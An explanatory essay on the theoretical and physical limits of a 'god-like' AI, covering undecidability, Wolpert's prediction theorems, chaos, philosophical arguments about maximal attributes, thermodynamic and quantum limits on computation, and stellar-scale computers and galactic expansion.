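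Suppose somebody writes a program called Checker. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Checker always correctly outputs whether that program would stop on that input. We can then use Checker inside another program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Checker outputs "yes", Contrary loops forever. If Checker outputs "no", Contrary stops.

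Contrary can now be given its own text. If Checker outputs "yes", meaning that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Checker outputs "no", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong in both cases, but we supposed that it was always right, so nobody can write Checker.

Computer scientists call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single program can answer all of them correctly. Many other questions about programs are undecidable for similar reasons, including some about whether a program will ever do something harmful. The proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so the limit applies even to a computer the size of a galaxy. It would also apply to a superintelligent program that had rewritten itself a million times, because it would still be a program.

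But the theorem rules out only a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it stops. It doesn't identify any particular program for which the answer must remain unknown. For any one program, a machine might find a proof that it stops or that it doesn't. A machine could also settle an enormous number of cases and output "don't know" for the rest.

If a program can use only a fixed amount of memory, there is even a method that always works in principle for deciding whether it will stop. Such a program can be in only finitely many states, so if it runs for long enough it must either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself for ever. Someone can find out which by counting its steps, because a program that has taken more steps than it has possible states must have repeated one. The count can be too long to finish in practice, since a program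 with a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

### Prediction from inside the universe

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved some limits on any device that is part of the universe it predicts. These limits do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or a shortage of computing power. They would still apply to a god-like AI even if it used some exotic physics that no ordinary program could match.

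Wolpert describes a device by how someone sets it up and the yes-or-no conclusion it reaches. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value. This definition covers observations and memories as well as predictions, because it doesn't specify how the device works or whether it reaches its conclusion before or after the event.

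No device can infer everything. Suppose a device answers questions with a lamp, lit for "yes" and dark for "no", and we ask it whether its own lamp will be dark. If the lamp is lit, the right answer was "no", and if it is dark, the right answer was "yes". Wolpert shows how to turn this into a question about the future of the universe. Suppose we take every state a deterministic universe could be in at noon today with the lamp lit, and use the laws of physics to work out what each will have become by next Tuesday. If we then ask the device, at noon today, whether next Tuesday's universe will be outside this collection of later states, its answer will be wrong, however long it has been running and even if somebody has typed the right answer into its program.

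In the nineteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew enough about the present to predict the whole future. Wolpert argues that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, even about a deterministic universe. He calls this result the "first (Laplace's) demon theorem" in a later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). The proof assumes that the intellect is part of the universe, so it applies to an AI but not to a God conceived as outside the universe.

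Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each predict the other if people can set them up independently. Suppose two companies own machines called Red and Blue, each with a lamp that lights to answer "yes". If Red can predict Blue, Red's owners can set it to answer "Will Blue's lamp be lit?", and the lamps will match when Red is right. If Blue can predict Red, its owners can set it to answer "Will Red's lamp be dark?", and the lamps will differ when Blue is right. If both companies choose these settings at the same time, the machines can't both be right, because the lamps would have to match and differ at once.

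If the machines are not independent, so that setting up one restricts how anyone can set up the other, each may be able to predict the other. Even if they are independent, the theorem allows Red to predict Blue perfectly, as long as Blue cannot do the same to Red.

Wolpert defines a "universal device" as one that can predict what every other device would conclude under any setup it chooses to force on them, and can infer every other quantity under consideration. He proves that there cannot be two of these and, "somewhat tongue in cheek", suggests calling his results a "monotheism theorem". The name overstates the result, which allows at most one universal device and possibly none. Such a device is also universal only relative to a chosen list of devices and quantities, since no device can infer everything. Wolpert shows that a physical device would have to be infinite to be universal, and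 no AI company is promising an infinite device. Even an infinite device could be universal only for a moment, because its own later self would count as a second device.

The same limits apply to power, if controlling something means both forcing it to take a particular value and knowing that it has taken that value. On this definition, no device can control itself, and no two independent devices can control each other.

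Wolpert admits that his limits often don't matter in practice. For any one quantity there could be a device that infers it, and a device fails on questions tied to its own output. People sometimes create such questions. Suppose a woman listens to an AI's prediction of what she will have for lunch and then orders something else. The AI can't announce a correct prediction, however well it understands her, but it may be right every time if it keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope until she has ordered.

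### Chaos

A more common obstacle to prediction is that small errors grow. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they reach a certain size. In 30 more days the errors would double 15 more times, so to forecast that much further ahead, we would need starting data 2^15, or about 33,000, times more precise. If our thermometers had been accurate to a tenth of a degree, we would now need readings accurate to three millionths of a degree throughout the atmosphere. To forecast 60 days further ahead, we would need data about a billion times more precise than we started with, and to forecast a year further ahead, about 10^55 times more precise.

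More intelligence wouldn't solve this problem. An AI could have a perfect theory of the weather and still get next month's forecast wrong for lack of data. It could design better instruments, but each time it halved the starting error, it could forecast only two days further ahead.

Unlike the halting problem, chaos doesn't make perfect prediction contradictory. In a universe without quantum effects, a being with exact data and unlimited computing power could forecast the weather forever. But chaos matters more in practice because it affects questions people want answered, and few people have a practical reason to ask a computer about its own lamp.

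Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, because that depends on tiny tremors, but a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving her hand. A machine that could not predict the world in ten years might still steer events by making small corrections every day.

### The best available combination

Because the absolute attributes raise so many problems, some theists attribute less to God. Nagasawa, in *Maximal God*, proposes that God has the "maximal consistent set of knowledge, power and benevolence". If omniscience is incoherent, God knows as much as any being consistently could. The proposal also addresses apparent conflicts between the attributes. David Blumenfeld, for example, argued that an omnipotent being could never have suffered fear or frustration, so it could not fully understand them and could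 not be omniscient. Nagasawa can reply that, if so, God has whatever mixture of knowledge and power is greatest overall.

Jonathan Kvanvig's review of *Maximal God* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two doubts. First, many combinations of qualities may be equally great, so Nagasawa's argument for one God could imply several. Second, a description can be consistent even if what it describes is impossible. For example, chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and most philosophers think it could not have been anything else, but logic alone cannot find a contradiction in "water is not H₂O".

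The equivalent for a machine is the physical-limit sense of god-like, and it faces a similar problem. Matter that a machine uses for memory is not available for telescopes or engines, so one machine might know more while another could do more, and there would be no fact about which was greater. Calling a machine "maximal" also leaves open how great the maximum is. If no physically possible machine were much cleverer than a good engineer, the cleverest one would still be maximal, but few people would call it god-like.

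In the draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, Barta (2023) replaces God's three perfect attributes with three optimal ones. He defines a god-like superintelligence as one that is as powerful, as intelligent and as well aligned as a physical system can be, where "aligned" stands in for morally good. He argues that no such machine can exist. In most engineering problems, the design that is best in one respect is not the best in another. The "Pareto frontier" is the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without becoming worse in another. If even one increase in capability along this frontier reduces alignment, no machine can have the most of both.

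The argument is valid, so the question is whether there is such a trade-off. Barta thinks we should assume so by default, because one example would establish it, whereas to rule it out we would have to check every possible increase in capability. He also describes four ways in which it might arise:

- A machine might need so much energy to observe the smallest particles that the attempt would destroy it.
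- It might discover that there are no moral truths and stop acting morally.
- More efficient rivals might drive out machines that spend effort on doing good.
- A machine might become so powerful that it regarded morality as a code for the weak.

Barta accepts that some of these may seem implausible, but he gives them all some credence because nobody can strictly disprove them, which is a very low standard. The particle example doesn't meet even that standard, because a machine that destroys itself to learn something does not end up knowing it. And learning that there are no moral truths need not make anyone behave worse, since many philosophers believe this and still keep their promises.

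Even if there is a trade-off between capability and alignment, it may not matter much. No car can be both the fastest possible and the safest possible, but people build cars that are fast enough and safe enough. Similarly, an aligned AI might be slightly less capable than it could otherwise be and still far surpass every human.

Barta also argues only against an aligned god-like AI, because he includes alignment in his definition of "god-like". He thinks an unaligned one could be dangerous, so he wants conclusive proof that aligned superintelligence is conceptually possible before anyone may try to build any superintelligence. But proving that some machine could be optimal in all three respects would not show that the particular machine a company was about to switch on was safe.

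### Does falling short matter?

Some philosophers of religion worry that AI is already acquiring abilities traditionally attributed to God. In *The algorithm and the almighty*, published in Religious Studies, Madero (2025) asks what distinguishes divine omniscience from "algorithmic foreknowledge" if AI can predict human behaviour with great precision. One difference is certainty, since she describes the predictions as probabilistic. Another is scope, because a program that correctly predicts what 99 out of 100 shoppers will buy is still far from omniscient if it provides no information about what is happening at the centre of Jupiter. Madero suggests that theologians might put less weight on God's knowledge of facts and more on moral understanding and relationships.

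*Creatures and creators* (Brecka, 2025), from the same journal, puts humans in God's place instead. It asks what an AGI would owe us if we created it. Anyone who thinks it would have no duty to worship us has some evidence that people don't owe God worship simply because he made them. This comparison works just as well if the AGI is no cleverer than we are. *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Spanish theology journal *Estudios Eclesiásticos*, concludes that AI mirrors some divine traits but cannot replace God, because it lacks consciousness and faith. That reason would no longer apply if someone built a conscious machine, but the limits that Turing and Wolpert found would remain.

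People who fear god-like AI usually have the comparative sense in mind, and their concern doesn't depend on the absolute one. AlphaGo did not have to play perfectly to beat Ke Jie. The halting theorem limits the programs that people would use to check an AI just as much as it limits the AI. Wolpert's theorem doesn't protect us either, since it allows a machine to predict all of us as long as we can't predict the machine.

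The limits don't rule out most of the hopes either. A machine could find a cure for Alzheimer's disease without knowing whether every program halts, and it could design a better power station without knowing next month's weather. The limits matter more to anyone who wants an adviser that is never wrong, or a planner that can foresee the effects of a policy a century ahead. They also matter to anyone who would stop checking a machine's answers because it seemed to know everything. Such a machine could be right far more often than any human expert and still make mistakes that nobody else could spot.

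## Physical limits on computation

The theorems of Turing and Wolpert would hold even for a machine with unlimited energy. Real machines have limited energy, mass and space, and physics limits how much computing these resources allow. These limits quantify the physical-limit sense of "god-like".

### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a single yes-or-no piece of information, which a computer stores as a 0 or a 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, now known as the Landauer limit:

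heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 K), the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Landauer's colleague Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains where the limit comes from. The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. But erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two states of the memory become one. The difference between them must therefore pass to the surroundings, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules. This doubles the number of ways those molecules could be moving, which at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat. The formula assumes that the surroundings have a steady temperature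 and that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. It also depends on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy (roughly, disorder) never falls.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton challenged Landauer's principle with an imaginary device that draws work from a single molecule in a box. The device inserts a partition, detects which side the molecule is on, runs a "left" or "right" routine that lets the molecule push against the partition, and starts again. Bennett answers that the device must dissipate energy when the two routines return to the same first instruction. Its memory then no longer shows which routine it ran, so two states have become one, even though the program has no explicit "erase" instruction. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites an experimental verification of the principle that Bérut and colleagues published in *Nature*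 in 2012.

The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Erasing one bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so the Sun's whole output could power at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures a second at that temperature. A Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star, could in principle capture most of that output. A colder computer could erase more bits with the same energy, because the minimum energy per erasure is proportional to the temperature.

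### Computing without erasing

A computer doesn't have to erase information to compute. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that only logical operations that lose information must release kT ln 2 of heat. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had wrongly speculated that every logical operation must. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, because we can work out the input from the output. AND loses information unless the computer keeps both inputs alongside the output. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

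Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps. The machine records each step, so it never loses information. It copies the answer onto blank memory, which is also reversible. It then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the record to blank without erasing any information. Only the original input and the answer remain, and in principle the machine can release as little heat as we like.

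This saves energy but uses more memory and time. Bennett's record can take up as much memory as the computation has steps, and later methods use less memory but take longer. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026), nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one on both memory and time. The heat per step also approaches zero only as the machine slows down. A machine with nothing pushing it forwards would wander back and forth at random and need about a trillion steps to finish a million-step computation. Real machines also make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means erasing a wrong bit, which releases the heat that Landauer's principle requires. Engineers have built some reversible devices, but Condon and colleagues describe them as "not yet ready for widespread use".

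Condon and colleagues also point out that the heat from an erasure need not be lost permanently. Suppose a particle in a cylinder stands for 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when in the bottom half. Pushing a piston slowly down to the middle erases the bit, but we can recover the work by letting the piston slowly back out. If we push it quickly, we permanently lose some of the work. They therefore count only the unrecoverable loss. They compare two circuits that check whether every bit in a long random list is 1. One takes the bits in turn, and its total loss stays below a fixed amount however long the list is. The other combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It finishes much sooner, but its loss grows in proportion to the length of the list.

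The limit of 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second with the Sun's energy therefore applies to machines that keep clearing and reusing their memory, as nearly every computer people use today does. It does not limit how many operations other machines could perform with the same energy.

### How fast a computer can run

Even a computer that released no heat would have a top speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it was in:

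time per change ≥ h/4E

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A change of this kind counts as one step of a computation because nobody could reliably tell whether a smaller change had happened. The limit comes from quantum mechanics, which describes a state as a mixture of components that oscillate at rates proportional to their energies. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only when the components have moved far enough out of phase to cancel. This takes longer when the energies are low, because the components oscillate more slowly.

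A system that flips back and forth between two states can change up to 4E/h times a second. One that passes through a long series of different states can change only half as often, or about 3 × 10^33 times a second for each joule. An earlier, similar bound depended on how widely the system's energy is spread around its average. It seemed to allow a system with little energy to change arbitrarily fast if the spread was large enough, but Margolus and Levitin showed that this is impossible. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) note in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that some states reach the Margolus-Levitin bound exactly, so it can't be tightened in general. Splitting the energy among a thousand processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each runs a thousand times more slowly.

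Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. He put it at Mc²/h bits a second, where M is the computer's mass and c is the speed of light, or about 10^47 bits a second per gram. He derived it by combining the theory of noisy communication channels with the speed of light and the uncertainty principle. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls his approach "almost heuristic", and Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. But his figure was close to Margolus and Levitin's long-run rate for the same mass, which is exactly twice as high.

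*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues for a much lower ceiling of about 10^43 bits a second for a machine of any mass, on the grounds that a faster machine would complete each operation in less than the shortest time that makes sense in known physics. This limit might apply to a single component, but a machine with many components working at once can exceed 10^43 operations a second in total even if each one is fairly slow.

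### How much information fits in a space

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981:

number of bits ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

Here E is the total energy of the system, including the energy of its mass, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it, and ħ is h divided by 2π. Bekenstein got the idea by considering an object falling into a black hole. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, which grows by an amount that depends on the energy it absorbs. If the object had too much entropy for its size and energy, total entropy would fall when it fell in, which would break the second law. But the limit does not depend on gravity, since the gravitational constant drops out of the formula, as *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) points out.

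This bound is less secure than Margolus and Levitin's because its terms are hard to define precisely. In quantum field theory, the entropy of any region is infinite because of tiny fluctuations near its boundary. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) notes that one natural way of defining energy and entropy leads to violations. In *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008), Horacio Casini avoided the infinity by subtracting the entropy of empty space, and proved one version of the bound. However, *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (2024) says that nobody has yet derived the original inequality rigorously without relying on a particular model. Physicists are still proving special cases, such as the one in *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026).

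### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if the laws of physics were its only constraint. A kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's formula E = mc². If all of that energy went into computing, this "ultimate laptop" could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd's figure uses the rate for flipping between two states, which is twice the rate for moving through a long series of different states.

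Bekenstein's formula would allow the laptop about 10^42 bits of memory. Lloyd gets a much lower figure, 2 × 10^31, by estimating how many states a kilogram of energy could be in within a litre. Most of those states consist of radiation at about 600 million degrees. To use all its memory, the laptop would have to turn its matter into energy, and Lloyd says it would look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang".

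Using Lloyd's one-litre laptop as a computer would require a container for it and a way to steer every particle through the right series of states while shutting out all outside disturbance. Lloyd assumes that this is possible in principle but says that it is certainly not possible now. Even with perfect control of the program, the laptop would make errors that had to be removed. If it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing them would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and all of that power would have to pass through the surface of the one-litre box.

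Lloyd also considers squeezing the laptop into a black hole. It would run at the same speed with only about 4 × 10^16 bits, and it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Without a theory of quantum gravity, physicists can't yet say whether anyone could read an answer in its radiation.

His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and experimental quantum computers already store one bit on a single nucleus. If every nucleus held a bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, the machine could perform about 10^40 operations a second without exploding. It would still be awkward to use, because reading just 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

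### The history of the universe and 400 decisions

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same reasoning to the observable universe. He multiplies its energy by its age and divides by ħ, ignoring small factors and assuming the standard account of the Big Bang. The result is about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information. This number covers only the past, but *Universal Limits on Computation* arrives at a comparable one for the future, because accelerating expansion puts most of the universe out of reach.

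A fairly small problem can use up all these operations. One example is finding out whether any combination of 400 yes-or-no decisions satisfies a list of conditions. There are 2^400 combinations, or about 2.6 × 10^120. A computer made of the whole observable universe, running since the Big Bang, could not have checked them all even if each check took a single operation. A universe that could perform a thousand times as many operations could handle only about ten more decisions, because each extra decision doubles the number of combinations.

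A quantum computer would do better. In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to search N possibilities in about √N steps instead of N. His method puts the computer into a mixture of all the combinations and then repeatedly strengthens the part that satisfies the conditions. For 400 decisions this takes about 10^60 steps, which is well within 10^120, but a machine that took 10^40 steps a second would still need about four trillion years. With 800 decisions, even Grover's method would need about 10^120 steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do much better if it can only test combinations.

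A cleverer algorithm can make much more difference, because it doesn't have to test combinations. Suppose each condition specifies whether the number of "yes" answers in a certain group of decisions is odd or even. We can then treat the conditions as equations and eliminate the decisions one at a time, as in school algebra. With 400 equations this takes about 400³ steps, or 64 million, which a phone could do in a second. Other kinds of conditions are much harder, and nobody knows whether there is a fast method for all of them. This is the P versus NP problem. Checking every combination requires 2^400 checks, but solving the problem may take far fewer steps.

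### Intelligence per joule

Several recent papers try to connect these limits with intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates a system's power use to its score on a measure of intelligence, taking Landauer's limit as the minimum energy needed to erase each bit. In *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), the score is a weighted average of the system's chances of success on a fixed list of tasks, so it depends on who chose the tasks. Part II also separates the energy needed to train a system from the energy needed to run it. The minimum power in these papers depends on how many bits the algorithm erases, so a better algorithm lowers it.

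*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) measures learning by how many new bits about its environment a system stores per joule of energy it uses. If the system has to reuse its memory, Landauer's limit allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. If the system receives blank memory from outside and the energy used to prepare it isn't counted, there is no maximum, because the system can copy the information reversibly with almost no heat. The paper also proposes a measure of control, based on how much a system's actions can affect what it later senses. It describes both measures as relative to a chosen benchmark.

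A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so under the Landauer limit it could learn up to 7 × 10^21 bits a second. People learn far more slowly than this, which suggests that the limit has little to do with their speed.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) aim to derive a limit on how fast AI can improve itself from a data centre's power, cooling and bandwidth. In their basic equation, each gain in capability depends on computing power, data and the efficiency of the algorithms, so a fixed power supply stops runaway improvement only if efficiency also has a limit.

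### From operations to intelligence

Current hardware is far from all these limits. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that an ordinary logic gate releases between a thousand and a million times the Landauer limit each time it switches. They also estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce each token, a short chunk of text, which is 5 × 10^19 times the theoretical minimum. But that minimum covers only 12 bits per token, while producing a token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, and today's chips erase bits throughout. The gate comparison is therefore a better guide to how much conventional chips could improve before engineers had to make them reversible.

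The gap in speed is bigger. A chip with 500 billion transistors, each switching two billion times a second, would perform 10^21 operations a second if we generously count every switch as an operation. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would be 10^19 times faster, and his ultimate laptop about 5 × 10^29 times faster. Physics therefore leaves enormous room for better computers, though people may never find a way to build them.

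A computer 10^19 times faster would not necessarily be 10^19 times more intelligent, or even noticeably more intelligent. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if we sped up a simulated mind and its simulated world by the same amount, nobody inside would notice a difference. Some tasks also have a best possible performance that is easy to reach. For example, the ultimate laptop could not play noughts and crosses better than a child who has learned never to lose.

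Other tasks, such as perfect play at Go, may be too hard for any computer. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but he says it is easy to invent a game too hard for a computer made from everything we could ever reach. A game with too many positions to search may still have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from heaps, a short calculation gives perfect play however many heaps there are. Nobody has ruled out a similar shortcut for Go on an ordinary board. To show that a limit on operations puts a task beyond a machine, we would have to know the fewest operations the task requires by any method. We know this for a few mathematical problems, but not for scientific discovery or for persuading people.

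## AI on the scale of stars and galaxies

Physics limits how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy and matter, so one way to compute more is to collect more of both. The first people to work out how far this could go wanted to know what a very old alien civilisation would look like through a telescope, and were not thinking about AI.

### Living off a whole star

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson generously estimated humanity's power use at 10^13 watts. The Sun gives out nearly 40 trillion times as much, but an industry that grows by one per cent a year grows a trillionfold in under 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. Jupiter also has enough material to surround the Sun. Spread over a sphere with twice the radius of Earth's orbit, it would make a layer two or three metres thick, and taking the planet apart would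 use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Dyson concluded that old civilisations probably surround their stars and that astronomers should look for the waste heat. He did not predict that humans would do the same, and he imagined the structures as homes rather than computers.

Science-fiction writers turned Dyson's idea into a solid shell, the "Dyson sphere", which would not work. Readers' notes on an online copy of his paper give two reasons. The star's gravity would squeeze the shell more than twenty times as hard as chemical bonds can bear. And because the star's pulls on opposite sides of the shell cancel out, nothing would stop the shell from drifting until it hit the star. A Dyson swarm avoids both problems, since each collector follows its own orbit and needs very little strength.

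In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use, rather than by their intelligence. His Type I used about as much as humanity did then, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses the output of its galaxy, about a hundred billion times more than Type II. Many writers now reserve Type I for a civilisation that uses all the sunlight reaching its planet, which for Earth is roughly 10,000 times what people use. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added decimals to the scale, with each tenfold increase in power adding 0.1. Humanity is at about 0.7 on his version.

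### Planets and stars as computers

In the early 1990s, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life, started discussing what a computer could do with resources like these. They called a planet-sized computer a Jupiter brain. Anders Sandberg, a member who had trained in computational neuroscience, described one such machine in detail in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) and named it Zeus.

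Zeus is a hypothetical computer, a ball of diamond 18,000 kilometres across with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A solid diamond ball collapses under its own weight once its radius passes about 9,800 kilometres, so Zeus could not be as big as Jupiter. Cables connecting distant processors fill most of the inside, leaving only an outer layer 1,350 metres thick for the processors. Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, one degree warmer than the space around it. At that temperature its surface can radiate away only about 10 billion watts, roughly the power Belgium uses as electricity. Zeus would have to run within that limit, so it could erase very little information.

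Large solid computers are hard to cool because, as they get bigger, their volume grows faster than their surface area. Sandberg returned to this problem in a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A ball that produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly like a hot modern chip, and cooled only by radiating from its surface would melt if its radius exceeded 29 centimetres. If it produced only as much heat per cubic centimetre as a human brain, the limit would be 2 kilometres. For one proposed kind of circuit, cutting the speed to 3 per cent cuts the heat by a factor of a thousand, so the ball can have a thousand times the radius and do about 30 million times as much computing. Sandberg still thought that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build than planet-sized ones, and that planet-sized ones would have to be reversible or consist mostly of storage.

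Robert Bradbury, another regular on the list, thought Jupiter brains were already obsolete. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) argued that something the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) proposed spreading the computers across shells around a star, nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight and gives off waste heat. The next shell out is colder, so it can run on that heat, and the last one radiates at close to the temperature of empty space. This nesting uses more of the energy the star provides. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a post in the same discussion, each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, to shorten the distance signals had to travel.

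Cold shells have to be enormous. Sandberg calculated that if a single shell cooled itself only by radiating, the best radius for processing information would be 629 light-hours, or about 4,500 times Earth's distance from the Sun. He dismissed this as far too large to be practical. Bradbury's proposal is much less detailed than its fame suggests, and he described his paper to a reader as "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. Four physics undergraduates at the University of Leicester analysed the idea in *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) and found that building a Matrioshka brain would take more resources than are currently available.

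In his book *Mind Children* (1988) and his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace", Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined humanity's machine descendants spreading outwards from the Sun and converting the matter they reach into thinking machinery. Physical exploration would continue only at the frontier, and nearly all activity behind it would be thought. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs. In the last, intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe until the universe "wakes up".

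All this hardware would still need suitable programs. Sandberg left software out of his paper, along with the limits on learning and program reliability, and warned that these might be worse barriers than physics.

### From Mercury to four billion galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the most careful calculation of how cosmic expansion might begin. They asked how hard it would be to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy reachable by anyone setting out now. They used exploratory engineering and made two extra assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including making things that copy themselves. The second is that any task that can be done can be automated.

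In "Eternity in Six Hours", Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg begin with dismantling Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron, to build mirrors. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, because the mirrors could be film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. In a talk, Armstrong called this the conservative assumption, since the bolder one would be that new materials would make dismantling a planet unnecessary.

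The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines dig up material and launch it into space electromagnetically. Other machines make it into collectors, which beam power back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that five years pass before a load of rock becomes a working collector. On these figures, a square kilometre of collector can power the lifting of enough material in five years for about 670 more square kilometres. The full swarm needs 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, but a few rounds are enough because the new collectors also power the mine. The machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and remove most of it in the last four.

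The blogger thequantummilkman criticizes this step in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Heat is an obvious reason to doubt the schedule. Lifting the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow another nine times that amount for refining and waste. If only 1% of the total became heat in the ground, and the surface had to stay below 1,000 kelvin to keep the machines working, then without very large added radiators Mercury would need about 1,300 years to radiate the heat away.

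But sending out the probes doesn't require a complete swarm. With a thousandth of the collectors, the most energy-intensive launch considered would take 250 days instead of six hours, and the heat from mining a thousandth of Mercury could escape in a couple of years. The objection is therefore more serious for a star-sized computer than for intergalactic travel.

Next come the probes. A launcher near the Sun supplies all their speed, so they don't need fuel to leave, but they do need it to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg use the rocket equation in its relativistic form:

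change in speed = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(starting mass / final mass)]

Here c is the speed of light, u measures how much push the rocket gets from each kilogram of fuel, and tanh is a function that never exceeds 1, so no rocket reaches the speed of light. The rocket must burn fuel to slow down its remaining fuel, so the starting mass rises steeply with speed. A nuclear-fission rocket needs a starting mass of 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload moving at half the speed of light. At 80 per cent of the speed of light it needs 32 million tonnes, and at 99 per cent it would have to be heavier than Jupiter. The faster probes therefore use fusion or antimatter.

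| Launch speed | Method of braking | Mass of each probe | Farthest galaxy reached (present distance) | Galaxies within reach | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

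The launch times assume a complete swarm and a launcher that turns half the power it receives into motion. They also allow for sending 40 probes to each galaxy in the hope that one arrives, because at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. After launches lasting hours, the probes travel for billions of years. Even the fastest reach only about one in forty of the bright galaxies in the observable universe, because cosmic expansion carries the rest away too quickly.

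Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that this would take little of the energy available to a civilisation that had already captured a star's output, not that anyone was likely to do it. The energy calculations support them. We know how much light the Sun gives out, how much Mercury weighs and how much energy a moving probe has. Engineers have also built solar panels, electromagnetic launchers and fission reactors, though no launcher has fired anything at close to half the speed of light. Fusion rockets don't exist, and nobody has made even a gram of antimatter.

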